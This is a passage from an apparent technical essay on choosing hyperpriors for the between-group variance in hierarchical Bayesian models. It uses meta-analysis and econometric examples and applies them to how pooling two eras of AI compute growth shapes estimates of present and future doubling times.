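| Exponential, mean 1.44 | 24% | 22% | 3.8% |
| Half-normal, scale 1.48 | 23% | 18% | 1.4% |
| Uniform from 0 to 2 | 23% | 15% | 0.2% |

The inverse-gamma stands out in the left-hand column, where it gives near-equality little more than half the probability the others do. In the right-hand column the outlier is the half-Cauchy, which gives a one-in-ten probability to a break of at least a thousandfold, whether faster or slower. That is Simpson's containment objection applied to AI, where a thousandfold speedup would cut a doubling time of 20 months to about 15 hours.

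Simpson doubted that the choice among the lighter-tailed families matters much and suggested trying several. His own example supports this when there are many groups. He fitted a model with 200 groups under two exponential priors, with U set to 1 and then 10, and the posterior median moved only from 0.42 to 0.49. An AI forecaster has only two groups, so the data can't be relied on to correct a prior that is off by a factor of ten.

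In meta-analysis, the convention is to err toward overestimating τ. Röver and colleagues note that this is often the less harmful mistake, because it keeps each study's estimate closer to its own result and widens the predictions. For AI eras, it is less clear which mistake is safer. Underestimating τ averages away part of the deep-learning break, while overestimating it makes absurd growth rates look plausible for the next era.

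### Defaults depend on the units

These priors depend on the units of measurement. Röver and colleagues point out that multiplying τ by a constant multiplies the implied spread of the groups by the same constant. A default such as inverse-gamma(1, 1) or half-normal with scale 1 is therefore a different assumption when the outcome is measured in test points, log doubling times or kilograms.

Gelman compared priors using test-score data from the eight schools. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the between-school standard deviation covered values up to about 20 points, with a slight tail beyond. With inverse-gamma(1, 1) on the variance, the posterior mean and median fell and the model pooled the schools more. The posterior nearly matched the prior, which was concentrated between 0.5 and 5 points, where the likelihood was nearly flat. Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) distorted the result further,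 with a sharp peak near zero.

This prior pulls the estimate down even though, by Simpson's calculation, 99% of its probability lies above 7.2. With eight schools, the likelihood is enough to rule out the huge values that hold nearly all the prior probability. Within the range that remains, the prior density falls roughly like 1/τ except very close to zero, so it favours the smallest values.

Inverse-gamma(1, 1) makes schools look alike, but on log doubling times it has the opposite effect and makes eras look drastically different. The probability that τ is below some value t is exp(−1/t²), so τ has only a 0.2% chance of being below 0.4. The central 95% of the prior runs from 0.52 to 6.3. On test scores, a τ in that range means that coaching effects differ between schools by a few points at most, whereas for AI eras it means that one standard deviation multiplies a rate by between 1.7 and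 about 500.

Changing the units of the data has the same effect. If Gelman had recorded the scores in hundreds of points, inverse-gamma(1, 1) would have given 99.8% of its probability to standard deviations above 40 points, twice the upper end of what the eight schools supported. Changing the base of the logarithm matters too. The observed spread of the first two compute eras is 0.93 in natural logs, but a forecaster who took base-10 logs of the doubling times would record it as 0.40. Inverse-gamma(1, 1) would then give a prior probability of 0.2% to a spread of 0.40 or less.

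The half-Cauchy with scale 25, which worked well for test scores, fails in the other direction on log rates, restraining the estimate hardly more than the flat prior it replaced. Its density falls by only 1.4% between τ = 0 and τ = 3, so it is practically flat over any range that makes sense for compute. About three quarters of its probability lies above τ = 10, where one standard deviation multiplies a rate by at least 22,000. For medical results on a log scale, Röver suggests half-normal or half-Cauchy priors with a scale of 0.5, a fiftieth of Gelman's 25.

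Current defaults have the same weakness, though their supporters acknowledge it. In *3 new priors you can't do without, for coefficients and variance parameters*, Gelman recommends a half-normal with scale 1 only after the analyst has rescaled the data so that a difference of 1 is large. In *Prior recommendation for scale parameters in hierarchical models too strong?*, a user on the forum for the statistical software Stan asked about the same default after finding standard deviations above 10 in a logistic regression. Someone replied that the default assumes parameters on roughly a unit scale. Log rates seem to meet that assumption, since a difference of 1 is a 2.7-fold change in growth, although the one break on record is already 1.32. To use the default, the forecaster has to decide whether a difference of 1 is large for AI eras, which is close to the question they are trying to answer.

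### Inverse-gamma against half-t in simulations

Brehm and colleagues used simulated data, where the true τ is known, to test how much the prior's family and scale each matter. They simulated 100 data sets for each true value in three kinds of hierarchical model and analysed every one under 14 priors, seven inverse-gamma and seven half-t. The half-t family includes the half-Cauchy (one degree of freedom) and approaches the half-normal as the degrees of freedom increase. Many of the priors came in matched pairs with the same scale and degrees of freedom.

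The results below are for the model based on the eight schools, with the schools' real standard errors. Coverage is the share of data sets in which the 95% posterior interval contained the true value.

| Prior | True τ = 0.4: average estimate | Coverage | Interval length | True τ = 10: average estimate | Coverage | Interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-gamma(1, 1) | 1.62 | 0% | 4.9 | 2.36 | 20% | 8.0 |
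| Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) | 2.46 | 100% | 12.3 | 5.25 | 88% | 18.7 |
| Half-t, 4 degrees of freedom, scale 1 | 0.99 | 100% | 3.4 | 1.14 | 5% | 4.5 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1.2 × true τ | 1.06 | 100% | 6.1 | 8.64 | 100% | 20.7 |
| Inverse-gamma, 4 degrees of freedom, scale = true τ | 0.50 | 100% | 0.9 | 10.83 | 100% | 13.2 |
| Half-t, 4 degrees of freedom, scale = true τ | 0.40 | 100% | 1.4 | 7.96 | 100% | 18.5 |

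Inverse-gamma(1, 1) had zero coverage at the smallest true value in all three models. In the eight-schools model, the prior alone nearly guarantees this, because it puts only 0.2% of its probability below 0.4 and the data are too weak to pull the interval's lower end down that far. The half-t with scale 1, a modern default, did even worse than inverse-gamma(1, 1) when the true value was 10. Its density at zero did not help in that case, and its scale was a tenth of the true value, which was too small for the data from eight groups to correct.

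When the scale was right, both families did well. The inverse-gamma usually gave shorter intervals, sometimes half as long, but it was more sensitive to a scale set too high. With four degrees of freedom, a true τ of 10 and a scale of 15, the average estimate was 14.3 for the inverse-gamma and 9.1 for the half-t. When the scale was too low by the same factor, the half-t underestimated τ more, averaging 6.6 against 8.1 for the inverse-gamma. Brehm and colleagues conclude that the most important decision is choosing a reasonable scale, based on prior knowledge of how large τ is likely to be.

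The perfect coverage in the lower rows came from priors whose scale was set using the true τ, which no analyst would know in practice. When the true τ was 0.4, the estimates also barely changed from one data set to the next. Under the half-t with the correct scale, the typical error over 100 data sets was 0.006, far too small for estimates that depended much on the data. Even with eight groups, the analysis was mostly returning the number that had gone into the prior.

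### Matching the prior to a plausible value

If the scale matters more than the family, an inverse-gamma with a well-chosen scale might work well. Liu (2025) makes that case in *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models*. The analyst picks a plausible value m for the variance and a number a that expresses confidence in it, then sets the scale b = m(a + 1) so that the prior's mode is exactly m. Liu argues that many researchers will keep using inverse-gamma priors because popular software offers them, so they need a sound way to choose the parameters.

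Liu simulated data with 10, 30 or 100 groups and set m to the true variance, a deliberate best case for the matched prior. Even so, the matched prior did hardly better than inverse-gamma(0.01, 0.01). Liu attributes this partly to the units again, since the simulated variances were close to 1, where the supposedly vague prior happened to work. In a small follow-up of 20 replications with variances of 10,000, the vague prior underestimated the between-group variance by nearly 19% when there were few groups, while the matched prior was centred on the true value.

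Liu tested the method on real science scores from a US sample of 273 schools, where the variance between schools was about 150. Liu then analysed only 30 of those schools, with five pupils each. A flat prior gave a 95% interval 360 units wide, and inverse-gamma(0.01, 0.01) pushed the estimate towards zero. The matched prior gave an estimate of 153 with an interval about 140 wide, but m came from the full sample, so the estimate mainly reflects the prior. The median stayed at 153 when Liu varied the prior's strength by 25% either way, but this is expected when m is unchanged and doesn't show what would happen if m were wrong.

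There is no larger sample of AI eras from which to take m. Liu also tried taking m from the data under analysis, by fitting 30 groups with a flat prior and using the result to set m for a second fit. Coverage fell modestly, from 95–96% to 92–93%. With two eras, this method would use the single break between them both to set the prior and to update it.

The strength of the prior is also a problem. Liu suggests values of a between 2 and 5 for gentle regularisation. This is equivalent to adding four to ten degrees of freedom of imaginary data, while two eras supply only one. Suppose a forecaster thinks 0.5 is a plausible value for τ and chooses a = 3. Then m = 0.25 and b = 1, and the prior puts 90% probability on τ between 0.40 and 1.1. The implied prior on the break is a Student-t with six degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.82. The forecaster might accept that if they had good reasons for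 choosing 0.5, but the prior would outweigh the record of AI progress by six to one.

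## How the hyperprior erases or exaggerates the deep-learning break

A badly chosen hyperprior can do more harm when the data measure each era's own rate less precisely. With the published compute figures, it does very little harm. With the same gap but noisier figures, it can put the estimated break anywhere from nothing to 3.7-fold. In both cases it acts through the pooling weight B.

### The older era as weaker evidence

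The formula for B, derived earlier by multiplying two shares, also has a shorter derivation that is easier to interpret. As before, era 1 is the deep-learning era and era 2 is the period before it. A forecaster has two pieces of evidence about the deep-learning rate θ_1. The first, y_1, differs from θ_1 only by measurement error, with variance s_1². The second, y_2, is the older era's estimate. It has measurement error with variance s_2², and it also measures a different era's rate. Each era's true rate varies around the shared mean with variance τ², so the difference between the two rates has variance 2τ². As evidence about θ_1, y_2 therefore has variance s_2² + 2τ².

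The best combination of two independent measurements weights each by the inverse of its variance. With a flat prior on μ, the older era's share of the total weight is

B = [1/(s_2² + 2τ²)] / [1/s_1² + 1/(s_2² + 2τ²)] = s_1² / (s_1² + s_2² + 2τ²)

In words, the older era counts as a measurement of the present rate whose variance is inflated by 2τ².

Röver and Friede (2018), in *Dynamically borrowing strength from another study through shrinkage estimation*, turn this reading into a model. They treat one study as the reference and the other as a measurement of the same quantity with an unknown offset. For two studies and a flat prior on the mean, they prove that this gives the same estimates as the usual hierarchical model. That partly answers the worry about exchangeability, because a forecaster can use the formula without believing that both eras came from a common pool. But the offset is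 centred on zero, so before seeing the data the forecaster must still consider the older era equally likely to have been faster or slower than the newer one.

This inflation leaves the older era with only a fraction s_2² / (s_2² + 2τ²) of the information it would have if both eras shared one rate. For the compute data, that fraction is about 10% at τ = 0.3, equivalent to having fewer than two early systems instead of 19. At τ = 0.92, the best-fitting value, it is about 1%. Adding more early systems would hardly help, because even if the older era's rate were known exactly, B could not exceed s_1² / (s_1² + 2τ²), which is 0.16 at τ = 0.3.

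Because τ is unknown, a Bayesian forecaster averages B over the posterior for τ and moves the estimate by that fraction of the gap. Röver and Friede (2020), in *Bounds for the weight of external data in shrinkage estimation*, prove two limits on this average. It can never exceed B at τ = 0, whatever the hyperprior or the estimates. For a given hyperprior, the average is largest when the two estimates coincide, because a wider gap shifts the posterior towards larger τ. The forecaster can calculate both limits from the standard errors alone.

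### Precise data

For the compute figures from Sevilla and colleagues, the first limit is 0.65, so no hyperprior can move the deep-learning doubling time above 13.4 months. At the best-fitting τ of 0.92, the estimate is 5.9 months, compared with 5.7 months without pooling.

Ordinary hyperpriors all give results near the bottom of that range, because the likelihood at τ = 0 is only about a millionth of its peak. A half-normal with scale 0.5 gives an average B of 0.05 and a doubling time of 6.1 months. The half-Cauchy with scale 1 and inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) both give 5.9 months, and inverse-gamma(1, 1) gives 5.8. These estimates of the present doubling time differ by about nine days, even though the priors on τ are very different.

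Only a very tight prior does worse. A half-normal with scale 0.1 gives τ a 0.3% chance of exceeding 0.3, which amounts to near-certainty that AI eras resemble one another. Even this prior raises the estimate only to 7.5 months.

The inverse-gamma(ε, ε) prior, with the same small number ε in both places, would erase the break completely as ε goes to zero. The posterior then piles up at τ = 0, as it does under a flat prior on log τ. But with data this precise, ε would have to be around 10 to the power of minus 1.5 million before the pile at zero held half the probability. (The exact figure relies on the normal curve far out in its tail, where nobody should trust it.)

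The newer compute data make the present estimate even less sensitive to pooling. With the trend that Epoch AI fitted to 428 models, the deep-learning standard error is so small that even complete pooling gives a doubling time of about 6 months. Complete pooling would still erase the break, but almost entirely by lowering the older era's doubling time, so the error would be large for that era and small for the present.

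### The same gap with noisy data

Now suppose the two doubling times were again 21.3 and 5.7 months, but each log estimate had a standard error of 0.8. This hypothetical case represents measures of AI progress with much thinner records than compute. The 95% interval for the deep-learning doubling time would run from about 1.2 to 27 months. The log gap of 1.32 would be only 1.2 standard errors, so a forecaster could not even be confident that progress had sped up.

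The likelihood is now nearly flat across values of τ that imply very different amounts of pooling. It peaks at τ = 0.48 and stays within about 3% of that peak from τ = 0 to 0.8. Over the same range, B falls from 0.50 to 0.25.

To see how the hyperprior settles the matter, take the half-normal with scale 0.5. Its density is proportional to exp(−2τ²). The average of B is

average B = ∫ B(τ) L(τ) p(τ) dτ / ∫ L(τ) p(τ) dτ

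where L is the marginal likelihood and p the hyperprior. Five values of τ are enough to work this out by hand. In the table, the likelihood is a fraction of its peak and the hyperprior a fraction of its value at zero. The weight is their product, halved in the first row because the range of τ stops there.

| τ | Likelihood | Hyperprior | Weight | B | Weight × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.974 | 1 | 0.487 | 0.50 | 0.244 |
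| 0.4 | 0.998 | 0.726 | 0.725 | 0.40 | 0.290 |
| 0.8 | 0.967 | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.25 | 0.067 |
| 1.2 | 0.865 | 0.056 | 0.049 | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| 1.6 | 0.750 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.0004 |

The weights add up to 1.534 and the last column to 0.609, so the average B is 0.609 / 1.534, or 0.397. Since the standard errors are equal, each era's estimate moves towards the other's by 39.7% of the gap. That leaves 20.6% of the original log gap of 1.32, or 0.27. e^0.27 is 1.3, so the estimated break is 1.3-fold, compared with the measured 3.7-fold break.

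The next table gives the same calculation for other hyperpriors. The ratio is the older era's estimated doubling time divided by the newer era's. All figures are original calculations.

| Hyperprior | Average B | Estimated ratio | Deep-learning doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-gamma(ε, ε), as ε goes to 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.3 | 9.6 |
| Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) | 0.32 | 1.6 | 8.7 |
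| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.31 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 0.28 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| Inverse-gamma(1, 1) | 0.18 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Flat | 0 | 3.7 | 5.7 |

The top and bottom rows both come from attempts to be neutral, but one removes the break and the other leaves all the measurement noise in it.

Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) favours small values of τ here, as it did with the eight schools, and about 35% of the posterior probability lies below 0.2. Gelman warned that analysts can't just set ε to a low value, because the posterior has no sensible limit as ε approaches zero. For the noisy eras, lowering ε from 0.001 to 0.000001 raises the average B from 0.32 to 0.40 and cuts the estimated break from 1.6-fold to 1.3-fold, even though the data are the same.

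Röver and Friede's second limit is a quick way to check how much the data contribute. Under the half-normal with scale 0.5, the average B is 0.40 with the 3.7-fold gap between the two noisy eras' doubling times, and it would have been 0.41 with no gap. The gap therefore barely affects the amount of pooling, and a forecaster could have predicted B before looking at either trend. With the precise compute data and the same hyperprior, the gap lowers the average B from 0.31 to 0.05.

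Röver and Friede recommend using such weights as a diagnostic but not to select the hyperprior. A forecaster who tried several priors until B looked reasonable would be choosing the answer directly.

### What counts as erasing

The measured gap includes noise, and pooling is meant to remove some of it, so a ratio in the table is not wrong just because it is smaller than 3.7. A hyperprior erases part of the break only if the estimate is smaller than the true break, and exaggerates it only if the estimate is larger.

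If the true break were twofold, the first five rows of the table would understate it and the last two would overstate it. If it were 3.7-fold, every row but the last would understate it. If progress had not sped up at all, only the first row would be right, and the largest break in the table, the one estimated under the flat prior, would come from noise alone.

Nobody knows the true break, so a fairer test averages over many possible histories. Gelman calls an estimate calibrated if, among all the cases in which it takes a given value, the true values average to that value. Calibration always depends on the distribution assumed for the true values. Suppose τ came from the half-normal with scale 0.5. Among histories with a noisy measured gap of 3.7-fold, the true break would then average 1.3-fold on the log scale. A forecaster using the half-Cauchy would estimate 1.8-fold, which is too high,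 and one using a flat prior would be too high by a factor of nearly three.

If τ came from the half-Cauchy instead, the true breaks would average 1.8-fold, and the half-normal would erase part of them. Each forecaster can call their method calibrated under their own assumption about τ. The two noisy doubling times can't settle the disagreement because the likelihoods are nearly flat.

### Why the best estimate of τ is often zero

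Many analysts skip the averaging and plug in a single best value of τ. For two eras, the marginal likelihood peaks where V, the variance of the gap, equals d². The estimate is therefore

τ² = (d² − s_1² − s_2²) / 2, or zero if this is negative

The estimate of τ is zero whenever the measured gap between the two eras is smaller than the gap's standard error. For the noisy eras, that happens with any gap of less than 3.1-fold. The measured gap of 3.7-fold is just above this threshold, which gives τ = 0.48 and an estimated break of 1.4-fold. If the measured gap had been threefold, τ would have been zero and the estimated growth rates of the two eras would have been identical.

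A zero estimate is weak evidence that eras are alike. If τ were 0.92, two eras with standard errors of 0.8 would still produce an estimate of zero 49% of the time. With the compute data's standard errors, the figure is 14%. Zero estimates can remain common even with more groups. *Avoiding Boundary Estimates in Linear Mixed Models Through Weakly Informative Priors* (Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues, 2012) reports that 37% of estimates were zero in simulations of ten groups with a true τ of 0.5 and standard errors of 1.

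They also describe a real model of how income affects voting in the US states, which let the effect differ from state to state. For one election year, the estimated variance of the unexplained differences was zero, which implied that a few state characteristics predicted the effect perfectly, and they saw no reason to believe that.

Their remedy is a prior that makes a zero estimate impossible. It has the density

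p(τ) ∝ τ · exp(−λτ)

which is a gamma distribution with shape 2. (This is a different family from the inverse-gamma.) The density is zero at τ = 0, so the highest point of the posterior can't be there. It then rises in a straight line, so it doesn't rule out small positive values that the data support. The inverse-gamma meets the first condition but not the second, because its density stays almost at zero over a whole range of small τ.

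By default, λ goes to zero, which makes the prior density proportional to τ. When the ordinary estimate is zero, this prior moves it to about one standard error above zero. Near zero, the log likelihood is approximately −τ²/(2·se²), where se is the standard error of the estimate of τ. Adding log τ from the prior and setting the slope of the sum to zero gives 1/τ = τ/se², so τ = se.

With two eras, the result also depends on how the analyst handles the unknown mean μ. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the best-fitting μ together with τ, whereas the marginal likelihood used so far averages over μ. This choice makes a large difference here, as the noisy eras show.

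| Method for choosing a single τ | τ | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | 1.0 |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| Maximum likelihood with the default zero-avoiding prior | 1.10 | 2.4 |
| Marginal likelihood with the default zero-avoiding prior | infinite | 3.7 |

Chung and colleagues use the third method, and it works as they intended. The fourth fails because the two-era marginal likelihood falls only like 1/τ, while the prior, which was designed to prevent complete pooling, rises like τ. Their product keeps increasing towards a limit, so the best estimate of τ is infinite and the eras are not pooled at all.

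*A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models* (2013) reports that its default estimate approximates the posterior median under a noninformative prior, but with two eras and a flat prior, there is no finite median.

For small numbers of groups, Chung and colleagues suggest giving the prior a finite scale by setting 1/λ to the analyst's estimate of τ. If a forecaster with the noisy eras sets 1/λ to 0.5, the fourth method gives τ = 0.50, the same as the forecaster's guess, and a 1.4-fold break. Setting it to 1 gives τ = 0.82 and a twofold break.

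Zero-avoiding priors matter mainly to forecasters who want a single estimate of τ. A forecaster who averages over the whole posterior already gives weight to positive values, so a prior with positive density at zero does no harm. Chung and colleagues themselves call the exponential and half-Cauchy excellent choices for this kind of averaging.

### Which error is safer

Meta-analysts tend to prefer overestimating τ to underestimating it, and the compute data are an example of why. Complete pooling, which sets τ to zero, gives a 95% interval of 10.8 to 16.7 months for the two eras' shared doubling time. That interval falls entirely between the two eras' published intervals, so it is wrong for both eras, and on the log scale it is narrower than either published interval. Overestimating τ would only have left the forecaster with the deep-learning era's own estimate and interval.

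Medical researchers also prefer a larger τ because they often combine a small randomised trial with a large patient registry, and they worry that the registry will dominate the estimate. A larger τ reduces the registry's influence, just as it reduces the influence of nearly six decades of slower growth on an estimate for recent AI. But a larger τ also discards useful evidence, and Röver and colleagues endorse it only "within reasonable limits".

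One of Röver and Friede's examples quantifies this. A trial of the antibiotic doxycycline for Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a very rare brain disease, could recruit only 12 patients, while an observational study had 88. The trial data alone gave an estimate that the drug multiplied the death rate by 0.84, with a 95% interval of 0.24–2.9. Borrowing from the larger study under a half-normal hyperprior with scale 0.5 changed the estimate to 0.69 and narrowed the interval to 0.31–1.6, making it about a third shorter on the log scale. Doubling the hyperprior's scale reversed nearly a third of that narrowing.

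The noisy AI eras would pay the same price. If both really had one growth rate, pooling them would be worth as much as doubling the data on the deep-learning era, and a forecaster who refused to pool would lose all of that. The forecaster would also keep the noise. With no true break at all, half of all measured gaps would be at least 2.1-fold in one direction or the other, and about a quarter would be at least 3.7-fold. The wide interval around such a gap would be an honest one, but people tend to repeat the headline ratio and drop the interval. (Choosing the dates of the eras after seeing the trend can inflate the gap further.)

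Without pooling, the expected squared error of the estimated log break is s_1² + s_2². With complete pooling, the estimated break is always zero, so the squared error is the square of the true log break. The two errors are equal when the true log break is as large as the standard error of the gap, and the same threshold holds for the error in the deep-learning rate itself.

Complete pooling beats no pooling when the break is smaller than a threshold, which is 1.26-fold for the compute data and 3.1-fold for the noisy eras. The 95% interval for the actual break in the compute data starts at 2.4-fold, so overestimating τ is clearly the safer error there. For the noisy eras, complete pooling would be better even with a twofold speed-up, which most people would call a new era. The usual advice to overestimate τ therefore fails over a good part of the range a forecaster might consider plausible.

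A compromise does better than either extreme for most of that range. Always keeping a fifth of the measured log gap, which is roughly what the half-normal with scale 0.5 does with the noisy figures, gives a lower expected squared error than no pooling whenever the true break is less than fourfold. For larger breaks, no pooling has the lower error, and the hyperprior's tail becomes important. If the noisy measurements had shown a 20-fold gap, the half-normal with scale 0.5 would have reduced it to 2.7-fold, while the half-Cauchy with scale 1 would have left about 8-fold. The half-Cauchy's heavy tail, which also produces absurd histories in simulation, allows a very large break to show in the estimate even when the data are poor.

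## What the variance does to a forecast of the next era

A new era has no data of its own, so the model can only draw its rate from the shared distribution, whose spread is τ. The choice among ordinary hyperpriors can therefore move the ends of the forecast range by decades, even though it moves the estimate of the present doubling time by only days when the compute data are precise.

Two errors add up in such a forecast. The new era's log rate will differ from the mean μ by a random amount with variance τ², and the forecaster doesn't know μ either. If the data measure two eras precisely, the best estimate of μ is their average, which has variance τ²/2. Together,

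variance of the next era's log rate = τ² + τ²/2 = 1.5τ²

With measurement error, the second term becomes 1 / [1/(s_1² + τ²) + 1/(s_2² + τ²)]. The table applies the full expression to the two compute eras. Its figures, like all the AI forecasts below, are original calculations.

| τ | Present doubling time, 95% range | Next era's doubling time, 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.0–9.8 months | 5.4–25 months |
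| 1 | 4.0–8.4 months | 1 month–10 years |
| 3 | 3.9–8.3 months | 6 hours–1,240 years |

The 95% interval for τ from the two eras runs from 0.38 to 30, and all three values are inside it or just below it. Someone forecasting the present hardly needs to choose between them.

### Averaging over τ

A Bayesian forecaster averages these ranges over the posterior for τ instead of picking one value. The next table shows the results for four hyperpriors, with the two measured rates treated as exact to simplify the integrals. The median is 11 months in every row because the distribution is symmetric around the average of the two log doubling times.

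| Hyperprior | Middle 50% | 95% range | Mean doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 6.4–19 months | 1.7 months–6 years | 18 months |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 5.1–24 months | 17 days–18 years | infinite |
| Inverse-gamma(1, 1) | 4.4–28 months | 7 days–42 years | infinite |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 4.4–28 months | 2 days–165 years | infinite |

The middle halves of the forecasts are fairly similar, and those of the inverse-gamma and the half-Cauchy are practically identical. The observed break influences this range somewhat, since it makes very small values of τ unlikely. Further out, the forecast depends mostly on the hyperprior's tail, and the upper limit rises from 6 to 165 years.

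### Infinite averages

With two eras, the half-Cauchy prior also gives the next era's log rate an infinite variance. Given τ, the variance is 1.5τ², so the overall variance depends on the posterior mean of τ². The posterior density of τ falls only as 1/τ³ for large τ, too slowly for that mean to be finite. With a third era, the mean and the variance are both finite.

A finite mean doubling time is harder to get. The doubling time is the exponential of a normal variable, and the mean of such a quantity exceeds its median by a factor that grows very fast with the variance:

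mean doubling time = median × exp(0.75τ²)

The median forecast is 11 months at both τ = 1 and τ = 3, but the mean rises from about 24 months to about 790 years. For the mean to stay finite when averaged over all τ, the hyperprior has to fall fast enough to cancel the factor exp(0.75τ²). The half-Cauchy, the inverse-gamma and even the exponential fall too slowly. A half-normal with scale A falls like exp(−τ²/2A²), so it gives a finite mean only if 1/(2A²) is greater than 0.75, which requires A below about 0.82. Close to that limit the mean is very sensitive to A. It is 18 months for A = 0.5, 53 months for A = 0.8, and infinite for A = 0.82.

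Adding eras barely relaxes the condition. For J eras the limit on the scale is √(J/(J + 1)), which is always less than 1. The half-normal with scale 1, the default that Gelman and his colleagues came to favour, therefore gives an infinite mean doubling time for a new era however many earlier eras there are. With many eras the practical effect is small, because the data leave almost no probability on the values of τ responsible for the infinite mean.

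The mean growth rate is infinite under the same conditions, since the distribution is symmetric on the log scale. A forecaster who reported averages could therefore use the same distribution to predict infinitely slow growth from the mean doubling time or infinitely fast growth from the mean growth rate. Simulation can conceal this because the average of any finite number of draws is finite, but that average depends mostly on the few most extreme draws and changes from run to run.

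Quantiles exist for every proper posterior, and the median doubling time and the median growth rate describe the same forecast. A forecast for a new era should therefore consist of a median and quartiles, with any outer quantiles labelled with the hyperprior that produced them.

### Learning from seven regimes

Economists have tried the same kind of forecast with more eras to learn from. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, modelled a series that changes its behaviour abruptly at unknown dates. They call the stretches between breaks regimes, which correspond to eras here. Within regime j, this month's interest rate r_t depends on last month's:

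r_t = a_j + φ_j · r_(t−1) + error

φ_j measures persistence. The rate drifts slowly when φ_j is close to 1 and grows explosively when it is above 1. The intercept a_j and persistence φ_j of every regime come from one shared normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, and the error sizes also come from a shared distribution. Each month, the series either stays in its regime or moves to a new one, and it never returns to an old one.

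To forecast a rate several months ahead, the method first fits the break dates, the regimes' parameters and the shared distribution together by Gibbs sampling. It then estimates the probability that the latest regime will last until the target month. If the regime lasts, the forecast uses its parameters. If a break comes first, the method draws a mean and a variance for the shared distribution from the posterior, and then draws the new regime's parameters from that distribution. The forecast weights these cases by their probabilities, so new regimes count for more at longer horizons, where a break is more likely.

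Their data were monthly yields on three-month US Treasury bills from July 1947 to December 2002. They fitted the model to the data up to December 1997 and kept the last 60 months for testing. Among models with zero to seven breaks, the one with six had the highest marginal likelihood. It divided the data into seven regimes, each lasting about three to thirteen years.

The model that draws new regimes had a typical forecast error (root mean square) of 1.36 percentage points. Standard methods did worse: 2.06 points for a regression on the full sample, 2.00 for one on the latest five years, and 2.04 for one that gives older data less weight. A version of the model that assumed no further breaks had an error of 1.58 points, so only about a third of the improvement over the five-year regression came from allowing for them.

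Allowing for new regimes helped the forecast ranges more. If a model's ranges are right, the actual rate should fall in the outermost tenth of the predicted distribution 10% of the time. It did so in 18% of months for the full model and 35% for the version without new breaks. In 2001 and 2002, when interest rates fell sharply, it did so in 0% of months for the full model and 67% for the other version. But all 60 forecasts started from December 1997, so this tests the models on one stretch of history that probably contained one new break. In the abstract of the journal version, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006) still report better forecasts than a range of alternatives.

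Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011), in *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series*, ran a wider test on 60 series and found no method that was consistently best. Models with breaks tended to have smaller errors in their point forecasts, but models without breaks often scored better on the whole predicted distribution. The result for the whole distribution is more worrying for a new AI era, where the forecast is mostly a range.

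### How much the seven regimes taught

The hyperprior on the variance between regimes was the most important setting in the Treasury bill model. Pesaran and colleagues used a Wishart prior on the inverse of that variance. This extends the inverse-gamma to several parameters, and its scale, V, plays the role of b. They report that values of V below 0.5 left too little room for variation, so the regimes' estimates clustered around their shared mean. Results were stable when V was 1 or more, and they used 1. They give no forecast errors for the low values.

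Stability can exceed 1 even when the data haven't determined the variance. The seven estimates of persistence range only from 0.886 to 1.005, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. But the fitted between-regime variance of persistence is 0.198, which gives a standard deviation of 0.45, about eleven times as large.

The updating formulas in their appendix account for the difference. With seven regimes, the posterior mean of this variance is

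(V + sum of squared deviations from the shared mean) / 6

The prior alone therefore contributes 0.167 (1/6) of the 0.198. Much of the remainder reflects uncertainty about the shared mean. The visible differences between the seven regimes add less than 0.002.

So even with seven regimes, the hyperprior mostly determined the spread. Pesaran and colleagues estimated a mean persistence of 0.944. A normal distribution with that mean and a standard deviation of 0.45 would make about 45% of new regimes explosive. They were concerned about explosive behaviour and also fitted a version that restricted persistence to between 0 and 1, but its forecast error was almost the same.

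### From seven regimes to two

A forecaster can still use the same method for AI, combining a precise forecast for the present era with a vague one for a new era, weighted by the chance that a new era begins before the target date. Over a short horizon, most of the weight is on the present era, so a poor estimate of τ has little effect on the forecast.

Those weights are hard to estimate. The Treasury bill data contained six breaks in 50 years. If breaks arrive at random at a constant rate, the 95% interval for their frequency is one every 4 to 23 years. AI has had one clear break in 70 years, and the same calculation gives an interval of one every 13 to 2,800 years.

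The distribution for the new era suffers even more. Used on two regimes, the Wishart prior would have a divisor of 1 in place of 6, so V = 1 would make the posterior mean of the between-regime variance at least 1, whatever the data showed. But the loss isn't peculiar to that prior, and a classical prediction interval, which needs no hyperprior, gives a way to measure it. If J past rates are known exactly and come from a normal distribution, the interval extends from their average by

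t · S · √(1 + 1/J)

in each direction, where S is their standard deviation and t is the 97.5% point of a Student-t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. This range contains the next rate 95% of the time. A cruder range, from the lowest past rate to the highest, needs no assumption of normality. Before anyone sees the data, the next of J + 1 exchangeable eras is equally likely to have any rank, so it lies between the extremes of the others with probability (J − 1)/(J + 1).

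| Past eras | Half-width of the 95% prediction interval | Chance that the next era lies between past extremes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 × S | 33% |
| 3 | 5.0 × S | 50% |
| 7 | 2.6 × S | 75% |
| 39 | 2.1 × S | 95% |

For the two compute eras, the 95% prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from 15 seconds to 1.8 million years. Adding the large-scale trend as a third era narrows it to between 12 days and 24 years. The formula is correct in both cases. The first interval has to be that wide to give 95% coverage because the mean and the spread are both estimated from only two numbers.

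### Where to centre the forecast

All these forecasts are centred near 11 months, about twice the present doubling time. The model assumes the eras are exchangeable, so the slow decades before 2010 influence the forecast as much as the fast years since. Many forecasters would reject that equal weighting whatever the value of τ.

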